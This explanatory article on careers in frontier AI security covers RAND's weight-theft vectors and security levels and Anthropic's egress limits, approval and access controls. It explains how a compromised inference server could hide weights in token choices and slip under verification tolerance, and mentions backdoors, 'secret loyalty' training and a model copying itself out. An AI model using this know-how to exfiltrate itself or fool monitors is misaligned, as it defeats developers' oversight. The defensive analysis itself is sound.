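# Moving from conventional cybersecurity careers into frontier AI security

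## What frontier AI security protects, and who moves into it

Frontier AI security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the systems that train and run them, from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Most of this work happens at the companies that train the models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Research institutes, start-ups and government bodies do a smaller share.

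Few people have trained for frontier AI security because the field barely existed until a few years ago. AI developers therefore recruit conventional security staff from cloud companies, corporate IT departments, intelligence agencies, banks and chip makers. Only some of what these recruits know applies unchanged, and working out which parts starts with identifying what a developer has that is worth stealing.

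### One model, from data to customers

Engineers assemble a language model's training data by scraping text from the public web, buying more from commercial aggregators, and filtering and cleaning the result. Because most of this material is public, a thief gains fairly little by copying it, but an attacker who can add to it may gain a lot. *AI security* (2026), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes "poisoned" training data that plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger for later harmful behaviour. The developer's data engineers or a data vendor could plant one, and in a small way so could anyone who publishes a page that the scraper will visit.

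Training turns the text into a model through a long calculation that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts text well. The calculation runs on accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A training cluster consists of thousands of these chips, joined by fast networks and shared storage. According to RAND (2024), the US research organisation, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years of computing. RAND also cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

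Chips fail during training runs that last weeks or months, so the cluster's software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. After a failure, engineers restart from the latest one. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, and a long run can leave many of them in storage. Unless the developer restricts access, the researchers who start training jobs and the engineers who run the cluster can read them. If the developer rents its machines, some of the cloud provider's staff may have access too. Any of these people might also alter the model by changing the training code or a checkpoint.

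RAND advised developers to gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and to give fewer people access to them. In 2024, OpenAI described how it tries to limit access. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, an in-house tool called AccessManager gives researchers only the permissions a task needs, and only for a limited time.

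The cluster's users also have valuable knowledge in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some concern training itself, such as a new architecture (the structure of the model) or a better way of cleaning data, and others concern later stages. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language performance about every eight months. These insights are hard to protect because one training recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Participants in the RAND workshop behind the study pointed out that some of the most important ideas are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

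After the main training run, staff train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. This stage, called post-training, creates new checkpoints. It also gives a saboteur a new opportunity to teach the model what 80,000 Hours calls a "secret loyalty" to someone other than its owner.

To run the trained model and produce outputs, which is called inference, the developer copies the weights to servers in one or more data centres. Customers never receive the weights. They send requests through an API, an interface that accepts text from their software and returns the model's answer. Customers expect answers at any hour, so the developer can't simply disconnect the machines that hold its most valuable file. RAND counts this among the main constraints on isolating a commercial model. The servers also handle customers'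 data, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names weights, training data and customer data as critical assets. Outsiders first get legitimate access at this stage, and some use it to get round the model's refusals or to train a competing model on its answers.

Frontier AI companies also have to protect the ordinary systems of a technology company. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, lists them in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024): developers' laptops, email, Slack, shared documents, the code repository, websites, and the outside software libraries they all depend on. An attacker who wants the weights may well start with a laptop. Much of the job will therefore be familiar from the first day to someone from corporate security.

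### Why a theft cannot be undone

A company can change stolen passwords, and a bank can cancel a stolen card number. These remedies work because the stolen item is useful only while a system the victim controls accepts it. But stolen model weights can run on the thief's own machines without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch them off.

RAND found that a thief with the weights would need only two other things, computing power for inference and the model's architecture. It estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from them anyway. Stealing the weights is attractive because using them costs far less than training a model.

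Someone who steals a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Ladish's research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. A thief would have the same access to stolen weights.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak ended in catastrophe. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, and RAND accepts that protection matters less where similar capabilities are already available elsewhere, and not at all once the developer has published the weights. A leak is permanent, but the harm it does depends on how far ahead of other models the leaked one was at the time.

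The size of a frontier model's weights helps defenders, because moving terabytes of data takes time and may attract notice. Algorithmic insights lack this protection because they can be conveyed in far less data.

### Three jobs called "AI security"

Someone who searches for work in "AI security" will find at least three different jobs.

One is the use of AI for cyber defence. An analyst at a hospital, for example, might have a model read network logs and flag signs of an intrusion. Here the AI is a tool for protecting the hospital's records.

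Another kind of work is securing the AI products of an ordinary company. A retailer that puts a chatbot on its website has to stop customers from prompting it to reveal other people's orders. The retailer often rents access to the model through an API and doesn't hold the weights itself.

The third is protecting the developers of frontier models, which is frontier AI security proper. Their weights, know-how and clusters are at risk, and the possible attackers include foreign intelligence services.

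Official guidance mostly serves the first two. In December 2025, the US standards agency NIST released a preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile*, which focuses on securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. In NIST's slides on the profile, all three areas are about "the enterprise". Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) picks out the examples of power grids that use AI to balance loads and customer service teams that use it for first contact. A developer's security team could use much of this advice, but the advice doesn't explain how to protect a model checkpoint from spies.

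This confusion affects recruitment. The founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian company that sells an AI security course, asked cybersecurity professionals what they meant by AI security and reported their answers in *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* (2026). Protecting frontier developers from espionage was one answer, alongside AI tools for cyber work, enterprise deployments and compliance. The founder adds that professionals looking for a way in mostly find posts in enterprise security, governance or compliance. Many of these professionals were paying customers of the course, so this is weak evidence, though it fits the emphasis of the NIST draft.

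80,000 Hours defines the field differently again. It considers conventional cybersecurity work with AI tools useful but doesn't focus on it, and it includes two neighbouring fields: containing AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and checking that companies and states keep to agreements about AI. In practice, both overlap with protecting AI systems from attackers. For example, a rule that stops a spy from sending weights out of a cluster will also hinder a model that tries to copy itself out.

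### What the recruits did before

*Cloud security* engineers work for companies that rent out large-scale computing, or for organizations that use it. They decide which people and programs may access which machines, and they isolate customers who share the same hardware from one another. They do most of this by writing software, because they have many thousands of servers to watch.

*Enterprise security* is the broadest of the five. In a career review for 80,000 Hours, Jarrah Bloomfield describes staff who set up security systems, review IT configurations, test for weaknesses and advise colleagues. Their work covers laptops, user accounts, cloud services and applications. They spend much of the day persuading people, since nearly every new safeguard slows someone else's work.

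*Defence and intelligence* staff protect networks that foreign states are trying to break into. They work with security clearances, separate networks, guarded rooms and a rule that people see only what their task requires. Some have studied state hacking operations closely, or carried them out.

*Financial security* teams guard systems where an intruder can turn access into money within minutes. They watch transactions for fraud, make sure no employee can both create and approve a large payment, and collect evidence for auditors and regulators. Many also manage hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a cryptographic key without releasing it. RAND has proposed developing a similar device for model weights, which would answer queries without releasing the weights.

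*Hardware security* specialists work on chips, circuit boards and firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine. They design checks so that a device runs only approved code. They also attack devices, for instance by measuring power use to recover a secret, or by opening the case to see whether anyone would notice.

Demand for the five is uneven. In *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, a review of the field, Abbey Chaver of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving finds the worst shortage among mid-career engineers from AI developers, the largest cloud companies and national security, and among people who know AI hardware and systems in depth. 80,000 Hours lists infrastructure security, hardware and verification. Neither names banking, though Bloomfield mentions financial firms as good places to learn the trade.

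### How the career advice changed

The idea of this career began with a failed search by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2018 it started looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded, and more than a year later it still hadn't found one. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019), two of its staff, explained why in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their careers and donations to do as much good as possible. Good security people could take more prestigious jobs that paid six or seven figures. The role also matched no standard job title, and Open Philanthropy knew too little about security to judge the candidates.

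Zabel and Muehlhauser proposed that people already worried about catastrophic risks from AI or engineered pandemics should learn security, perhaps at Google or at an agency such as the NSA, and then return to work on those risks. They guessed that there was demand for roughly 3 to 15 such people at the time. They thought it more likely than not that the figure would pass 25 within ten years, and "plausible" that it would pass 75. One reader replied that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

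Ladish and Heim took up the argument in 2022 in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Anthropic's security team then had two part-time members, one of whom was Ladish. By February 2024, Ladish said, it had a few dozen members under Jason Clinton, who came from Google, and planned to double soon. If those jobs are the kind Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind, one company had about reached their ten-year figure in half the time.

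80,000 Hours made information security one of its priority paths in April 2023. Its article *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) cites AI companies that called these roles very important and hard to fill, and notes that people who don't get one would still have a marketable skill. Bloomfield's review, updated around the same time, was largely for beginners and covered degrees, help-desk jobs, certificates and free hacking exercises. Bloomfield also warned that many organisations keep a security team mainly to satisfy regulators and customers, and that people in such teams often find they are changing very little.

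In the comments on the forum copy of the review, a reader asked why an organisation with unusual aims couldn't just explain them to ordinary contractors. One reply described a company that had tried this, but its contractors still wrote the sort of policy that reassures corporate buyers and urged staff not to "be the reason [company] loses a sale". It is one anecdote, but it shows how contractors can keep a habit from conventional security even after a clear briefing.

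In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted to teach security to people who cared about AI risk. In its 2026 guide, which replaced Bloomfield's review and which Bloomfield advised on, 80,000 Hours instead recommends the path mainly to people with security experience, because they can learn the AI context faster than an AI specialist can become good at security. It advises them to start applying at once. 80,000 Hours also renamed the path from "information security" to "AI security" and narrowed its purpose, dropping pandemics and general nonprofit IT.

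The field is still tiny. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on securing AI infrastructure against catastrophic risks, equal to perhaps 40 to 60 working full-time, while Mileva's founder puts the world's cybersecurity workforce at around five million. Chaver calls the investigation behind the estimate "relatively shallow". The count also includes people who work on containing AI systems and on verifying how others use their computing power, so the number who guard weights must be lower. *We need non-cybersecurity people too*, another post on the forum, argues that people in IT operations, infrastructure and software engineering can help without retraining as security specialists, because somebody has to build the robust systems.

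## RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights

Much of the work of protecting model weights is conventional security. The best public evidence of how much is RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods of getting closer to the weights, and estimates which attackers could use each one. Sorting the vectors by the experience needed to defend against them shows roughly what a recruit from conventional cybersecurity already knows.

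### How RAND built and scored the list

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, and another six were prominent in the security industry. The others were two experts on insider threats and four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. RAND also drew on published sources such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques.

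RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack. It made exceptions for several AI-specific vectors, which most of the experts who commented on them considered new but likely to work. It also accepted a few advanced state methods because more than one expert testified to real cases that had never become public.

RAND then divided attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the best-funded state operations, and scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each class. Each score is a rough estimate of how likely one operation by that class is to succeed against an average technology company with only commonplace defences. Getting nearer to the weights counts as success, even if the attacker still needs other methods to reach them. The scores also reflect willingness, so an attack that a group could carry out but would find too risky gets a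 low score.

The experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's draft scores and then debated them at in-person workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND used its judgement to settle the scores rather than calculating them. It disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. The scores are informed opinion, precise enough to separate a criminal gang from a major intelligence service but not for the difference between a 3 and a 4 to mean much.

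### Nine categories and the experience they call for

RAND grouped the vectors into nine categories, and most of them match experience that conventional security staff already have.

| RAND's category | Vectors | Example | Closest background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | An intruder exploits a known flaw in a server that nobody has updated | Enterprise, cloud |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | A fake login page captures an engineer's password | Enterprise, financial |
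| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A bug in the login software lets an intruder in without a password | Cloud, financial |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A researcher leaves a checkpoint in a poorly protected storage folder | Cloud, enterprise |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A crafted prompt makes the server that runs the model execute an attacker's code | None fully; cloud is nearest |
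| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | A spy picks up the radio signals that a computer gives off and reconstructs the data | Defence and intelligence, hardware |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | A visitor leaves a doctored charging cable on a desk | Defence and intelligence, hardware |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | A supplier's software update carries malicious code | Enterprise, hardware |
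| Human intelligence | 5 | A foreign service bribes an engineer to copy a file | Defence and intelligence, financial |

The first four rows cover general digital intrusion, which accounts for 15 of the 38 vectors (39%). Five vectors (13%) are specific to AI. The other 18 (47%) involve physical access, isolated networks and stray signals, suppliers, or human agents.

An enterprise or cloud specialist has dealt with nearly all of the digital vectors. Attackers usually chain several of them. An attacker might trick an engineer into giving up a password, use a software flaw to gain an administrator's permissions, and then find a less protected copy of a checkpoint. The same could happen at an insurance company, where the copied file would hold customer records. The exception among the digital vectors is what RAND calls direct access to zero-days at scale. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's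 maker hasn't yet found or fixed. Ordinary companies are occasionally hit by one, but few have had to plan for an attacker with a steady supply.

Financial security experience covers less of RAND's list but is still useful. Financial security staff already guard master keys whose theft would undermine a whole system, and stealing such keys is one of RAND's access control vectors. They also require two people to approve large payments. The same rule at an AI developer would stop a bribed engineer from approving their own request to copy the weights.

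The physical vectors range from a planted device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. RAND says that many information security experts don't realise how accessible some of these attacks are, and mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Even the AI-specific category is partly conventional. Flaws in the programs that train and run models resemble those in any large body of software, and tampering with an outside machine learning component is a supply chain attack. Prompt-triggered code execution resembles an old web security problem, in which a program runs text as a command when it should treat it as data. Model extraction (recovering a model's parameters from its answers) and distillation (training another model on those answers) will be less familiar to most recruits, because the thief can use the same interface as a paying customer.

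### State tradecraft or machine learning?

By number of vectors, eighteen to five, an enterprise specialist who joins an AI developer has more to learn about state tradecraft (the methods of intelligence services) than about machine learning. But a simple count gives a military takeover the same weight as a phishing email. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the company that one of the study's co-authors runs, describes the vectors as "meaningfully distinct", but that doesn't mean they are equally likely or equally hard to learn about.

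Criminals as well as states use some of the 18, such as bribing employees and breaking into suppliers, and many enterprise teams already vet their vendors. RAND expected most security experts to recognise a majority of the list, which means at least 20 vectors. Someone who knew all 15 digital ones would need to know five more, and these would more likely include dishonest suppliers and bribed staff than model extraction.

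The feasibility scores are a better measure of what only a state can do, and by that measure the gap is eight vectors rather than 18. Those eight scored 1, meaning probably infeasible, for the three weaker classes of attacker, but higher for at least one of the two strongest.

The experts' disagreements are more persuasive than either number. They largely agreed about digital intrusion but disagreed widely about suppliers, physical access, isolated networks and human agents, and especially about zero-days at scale and side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from physical traces such as a machine's power use. They also agreed much more about what weaker attackers could do than about what states could do. RAND adds that even some senior security experts don't know about certain state tools, or assume they can't work. A newcomer whose last employer never expected a state attack will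 probably misjudge these methods too.

Part of the gap comes from security teams' habit of judging a threat by what the attack would cost. If a flaw that gives control of the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, a team may decide that nobody would spend that much to attack its company. RAND points out that this reasoning fails against a state that already has such a flaw and the staff and servers to exploit it, because using it once more costs far less.

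A specialist who ranks threats by published incidents will also rank state attacks too low. Most long-running intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

All of this suggests that tradecraft is the larger gap. Still, machine learning matters more than its share of five vectors out of 38 would suggest. Most experts agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, both in 2024 and for the future. RAND thought this should worry anyone who needs assurance that a model is safe, and called for more research. Some of that uncertainty is now gone. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that Chinese AI companies were using distillation against US frontier models (Townsend,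 *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026).

RAND also limited its list to the theft of weights. It left out the poisoning of training data and prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, except where the injection makes a computer run code. The omitted attacks are unlikely to help someone steal weights, so leaving them out makes sense. But frontier AI security also covers tampering and unauthorised use, and these attacks are among those that take the most machine learning knowledge to recognise.

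The list also leaves out some of what a defender has to know, because it counts only attacks. RAND observes that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to its full weights, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. To design that interface, a security engineer has to find out which research jobs do need the raw weights, and why. An enterprise security specialist would need this knowledge almost immediately, but none of the 38 attack vectors corresponds to it.

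Someone from enterprise security whose task is to keep a state from stealing weights probably has more to learn about tradecraft than about AI. RAND's list isn't enough to determine whether the same is true for jobs that centre on poisoned data or misuse of the model. A former intelligence officer would know plenty of tradecraft but might know little about how a training run works.

### Five security levels

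RAND used its classes of attacker to define five security levels. A system reaches a level if it can probably withstand the matching class:

- SL1 should stop amateurs, such as a hobbyist who tries well-known tricks.
- SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy opportunities.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, a class in which RAND also puts terrorists and disgruntled employees.
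- SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations.
- SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND first used the feasibility scores to decide which protections each level needs. It placed the defence against each vector at the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using that vector. The experts then helped adjust the lists, partly so that there would be other layers of protection if one failed.

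At the lower levels, most of this is ordinary good practice. RAND's later study of algorithmic insights uses the same five classes of attacker and lists 44 vectors. It found that the measures for its lower levels closely match industry best practices, which most frontier developers might already follow.

The upper levels are designed to stop much larger opponents. RAND cites the US Defense Department's 2020 cyber operations budget of at least $3.7 billion, and a remark by the FBI director that implied China had more than 175,000 hackers. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that works in secret. A developer has a harder job if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use force or legal powers against it at home. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the study, current methods probably can't secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

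A developer can drop a security level without changing anything, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially, and AI models are now helping attackers. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) describes how a tiny team from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used a rival's commercial model to break into OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI developers, in September 2026. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Getting into some of a developer's systems is still a long way from copying its weights.

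States are apparently using such tools too. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several agencies' networks, including sensitive ones at the CIA and FBI. Artex can automate attacks on many organisations in quick succession. Reuters couldn't verify the report (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, The Jerusalem Post).

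### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters couldn't confirm this story either, according to the Reuters text in The Jerusalem Post. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3.

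Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a fair objection to a precise rating, because outsiders can't easily check who can read a checkpoint or whether copying one sets off an alarm. They could rate a developer's security too high as easily as too low.

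Anthropic doesn't claim to be safe from the attackers that define SL5, though. Faisal writes that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar for stopping such attackers, but that it was investing heavily to get there. The dispute with RAND is therefore about how close Anthropic is to SL3.

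RAND's classification of insiders might explain part of the reported rating. Its third class of attacker includes disgruntled employees, so a developer could keep out every criminal gang and still fall short of SL3 if its safeguards didn't cover a capable insider. But Anthropic and RAND may define "insider" differently, and the published accounts of the assessments don't show whether they do.

The risk report also describes a more ordinary failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use the models. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic contained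 the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

RAND's list includes vendor access and exposed credentials, which enterprise security teams deal with every day. An enterprise specialist may know least about state tradecraft, but a developer that hasn't fully reached SL3 has plenty of work for someone who can manage vendors, keys and permissions.

Stopping states would require deeper changes to how a developer works. Mehta reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, although these measures could slow research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks developers should be required to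 do much more.

Rosen also argues that developers would benefit from the US government's classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. If most of the relevant attacks never become public, people who hope to learn state tradecraft before changing jobs can learn only part of it on their own. They will have to learn the rest from colleagues who have seen such operations from the inside. Developers are already recruiting some of those colleagues from US intelligence, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

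## Anthropic's limits on data leaving its systems

Anthropic has publicly described how it protects its model weights, so a recruit from conventional security can compare one developer's methods with what they already know. The main account is *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which the company released with the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in 2023 to tie its protections to what its models can do. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it turned on the safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't rule it out.

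Despite the similar names, ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use the same methods on many targets. It excludes states that single out Anthropic, as well as "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion the same month it activated ASL-3. Until then, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

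A disgruntled researcher who is allowed to request the weights therefore seems to fall within RAND's SL3 but outside Anthropic's standard. If so, Anthropic could fully meet its own standard and still rate below SL3.

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls, and that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles. It described four controls in detail: limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, restrictions on which programs may run, and stricter review of code changes. It considered most of these established practice at other security-conscious organisations. It regarded only the limit on outgoing data as a "more unique, experimental control".

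### How long two terabytes take to leave

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. It works for model weights because they are so large, unlike a stolen password, which fits in a text message. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte".

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file, or 16 trillion bits. The time a thief needs to steal it is its size divided by the speed of the connection. The thief can shorten this by compressing the file first. For example, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file four times smaller, but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

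| Speed of outgoing data | Full file (2 terabytes) | After fourfold compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

The theft could be over before an analyst has read the first alert at the top speed, but would take at least six weeks at the lowest. The extra time helps only if somebody notices the theft, and skilled intruders can stay hidden for years. Anthropic therefore combines the cap with monitoring, so its systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken through most other defences would find it very hard to finish before being noticed. In 2025 it called the controls "preliminary" and gave no figure for the speeds.

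A cap has to apply to the whole protected system. If a hundred machines may each send 1 megabit a second, an intruder who controls all of them can send 100 megabits a second, and a transfer that would have taken 185 days takes 44 hours. The engineer setting the cap must therefore find every route by which data leaves, including backups and error reports. Anthropic said that it learned a lot about its own data flows from this search, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

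The developer also has to move the weights, for instance from a training cluster to the data centres that serve customers. These transfers need a much faster route than the cap allows, and a thief could try to use that route. Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls as one of its next steps.

Models haven't always been large enough for their size to make them hard to steal. According to the notes for an older 80,000 Hours podcast with Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, a model costing millions to train might take up only a few gigabytes. Four gigabytes would get through a 1-megabit-per-second cap in about nine hours. If developers learn to fit the same abilities into much smaller files, the cap will be much less effective.

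### A busy service needs a high cap

A low cap suits a research system because researchers mostly need to take out small files, such as code, charts, logs and test results. Even a cap of 1 megabit a second allows about 11 gigabytes to leave each day.

Mass inference needs a high bandwidth cap. A service that produces a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) a day, at roughly four bytes each, sends out 4 terabytes daily, twice the size of the weights in the example. That averages about 370 megabits a second, and the cap would have to be higher than that to handle busy hours. Anyone who could use all that bandwidth could copy out the weights in half a day.

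A thief would more likely use a small share of the traffic. One per cent is 40 gigabytes a day, enough to remove the full file in 50 days or the compressed one in less than two weeks. Customer demand probably varies by more than one per cent from day to day, so the theft would be hard to detect with an alarm based on volume alone.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls an inference server may not need a separate connection to get the model's weights out. They can send requests like any other customer and have the server put pieces of the weights into its answers. A simple check for readable text would catch raw data, but steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one, is harder to catch.

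Language model output is well suited to hiding data because models choose each token partly at random from several plausible ones. A compromised server could pick one plausible token to stand for 0 and another for 1. The answer would still read normally, and an attacker who knew the scheme could recover the bits.

If every token carried one hidden bit and the attacker could collect every answer, the service above could leak the full file in 16 days, or the compressed file in four. A customer who received one per cent of the answers would need 1,600 days, or 400 with compression. Hidden data is therefore most dangerous when the attacker can see a large part of the outgoing traffic, or when the model is small.

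*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes monitoring answers for this kind of leak through inference verification, which tests whether the approved model would have given a particular answer. One way is to repeat some requests on a trusted machine, with the same weights and random numbers, and compare the results. A server that has been choosing tokens to encode a message will produce too many mismatches.

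The comparison can't require an exact match, because two runs may differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with them. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. The checker has to allow for these differences, and an attacker can hide a little data within that allowance. The study models the problem as a game between attacker and defender and derives limits on how much data could get through. Even an imperfect check is useful if it slows a leak so that it takes days or weeks, because incident responders then have a chance to intervene.

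False alarms are another difficulty, because an inference service runs continuously. If a test wrongly flags 5% of honest batches of traffic, the chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred independent batches is more than 99%. "Anytime-valid" statistical tests keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the defender checks the results. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which came out of the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, applies these tests to detecting the theft of weights.

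In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported a working prototype of inference verification, which checks that answers from its live service were produced by one particular set of weights. While building it, the company also began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. It plans to move some inference into isolated environments soon, although in May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two.

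This work needs people who understand both network security and how a model produces text. A cloud engineer could build the monitoring system but would probably need help deciding how large a mismatch is suspicious.

### How staff use weights without copying them

An egress limit matters only once somebody has reached the weights, and Anthropic's other controls are meant to make this rare. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, so a thief who takes over one employee's account still needs a colleague's approval. The permission then expires automatically.

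An approval requirement is weakest against an employee with a believable reason for access. Researchers at an AI developer work with models every day, so a request to use a checkpoint rarely looks strange. The approver may also get so many requests that they approve them out of habit. Requests stand out more at a bank whose staff rarely need to open the main customer database.

One remedy is to reduce researchers' need for direct access. In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic said it would provide research tools "without direct access to model weights". For example, a researcher might name a checkpoint and a set of test questions, and a program inside the protected system would load the weights, run the test and return only the answers and scores. Anthropic keeps outside evaluators further from the weights by having them use the API.

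Some experiments, such as those that change a model's weights or examine its internal calculations, need more than the model's answers. The researcher's own code has to run where the weights are stored, and it could copy them. The security team therefore has to decide which code may run there, and the usual safeguard is to have a colleague read the code first. Anthropic's 2024 plans included mandatory review of production code for this reason. But experimental code changes constantly, and reviewing all of it would slow research down. In a 2026 risk report on its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that its reviewed codebases held most of the important code for model development and infrastructure, but only some of its research code.

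Anthropic also restricts which programs may run on employees' devices. Under this control, called binary allowlisting, a device refuses any program that isn't on an approved list, so malware from an email attachment won't start. Anthropic said only that the list, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". The claim may be modest partly because programmers need approved tools, such as Python, that run other code, and an attacker can write a malicious script for those tools.

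### What a cloud engineer would recognise

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports list ten main controls for weights, and a cloud engineer will have used most of them. Several belong to identity and access management, which means deciding who may do what. Staff sign in with hardware keys that don't work on fake login pages, and only company-managed devices may connect to systems that contain weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to sign in again every hour. If a thief uses a stolen login from an outside network, the system rejects the request.

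Network segmentation, which separates sensitive systems from the rest, is just as familiar. Anthropic runs automated tests to check that machines which shouldn't communicate can't. It also stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter and gathers security logs in one place to look for anomalies.

The egress limit affects how well these ordinary controls protect the weights. Requiring people to sign in again every hour does little unless the connection is slow. In an hour, someone with a stolen cloud login could move 4.5 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second, which is more than two copies of the example file. At 100 megabits a second, they could move 45 gigabytes, or about 2% of one copy.

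Cloud engineers are used to encrypting valuable files and guarding the keys, which protects weights on a stolen disk. But a server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so an intruder who controls the running server can read them unless the decryption happens inside the chip. Conventional data-loss monitoring tools often search outgoing data for patterns such as card numbers. Weights are long strings of numbers with nothing so recognisable in them, and a thief can encrypt them anyway, so the volume and destination of outgoing data are better clues.

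Checkpoints add to the work because a training run keeps producing them and a thief needs only one. The cluster has to set the right permissions on each checkpoint as soon as it writes the file, since nobody can do this by hand every few hours for months. Having so many files does make it easier to plant a decoy. Anthropic planned to use fake model weights as bait. No honest user has a reason to open them, so a single attempt is a strong sign of an intruder.

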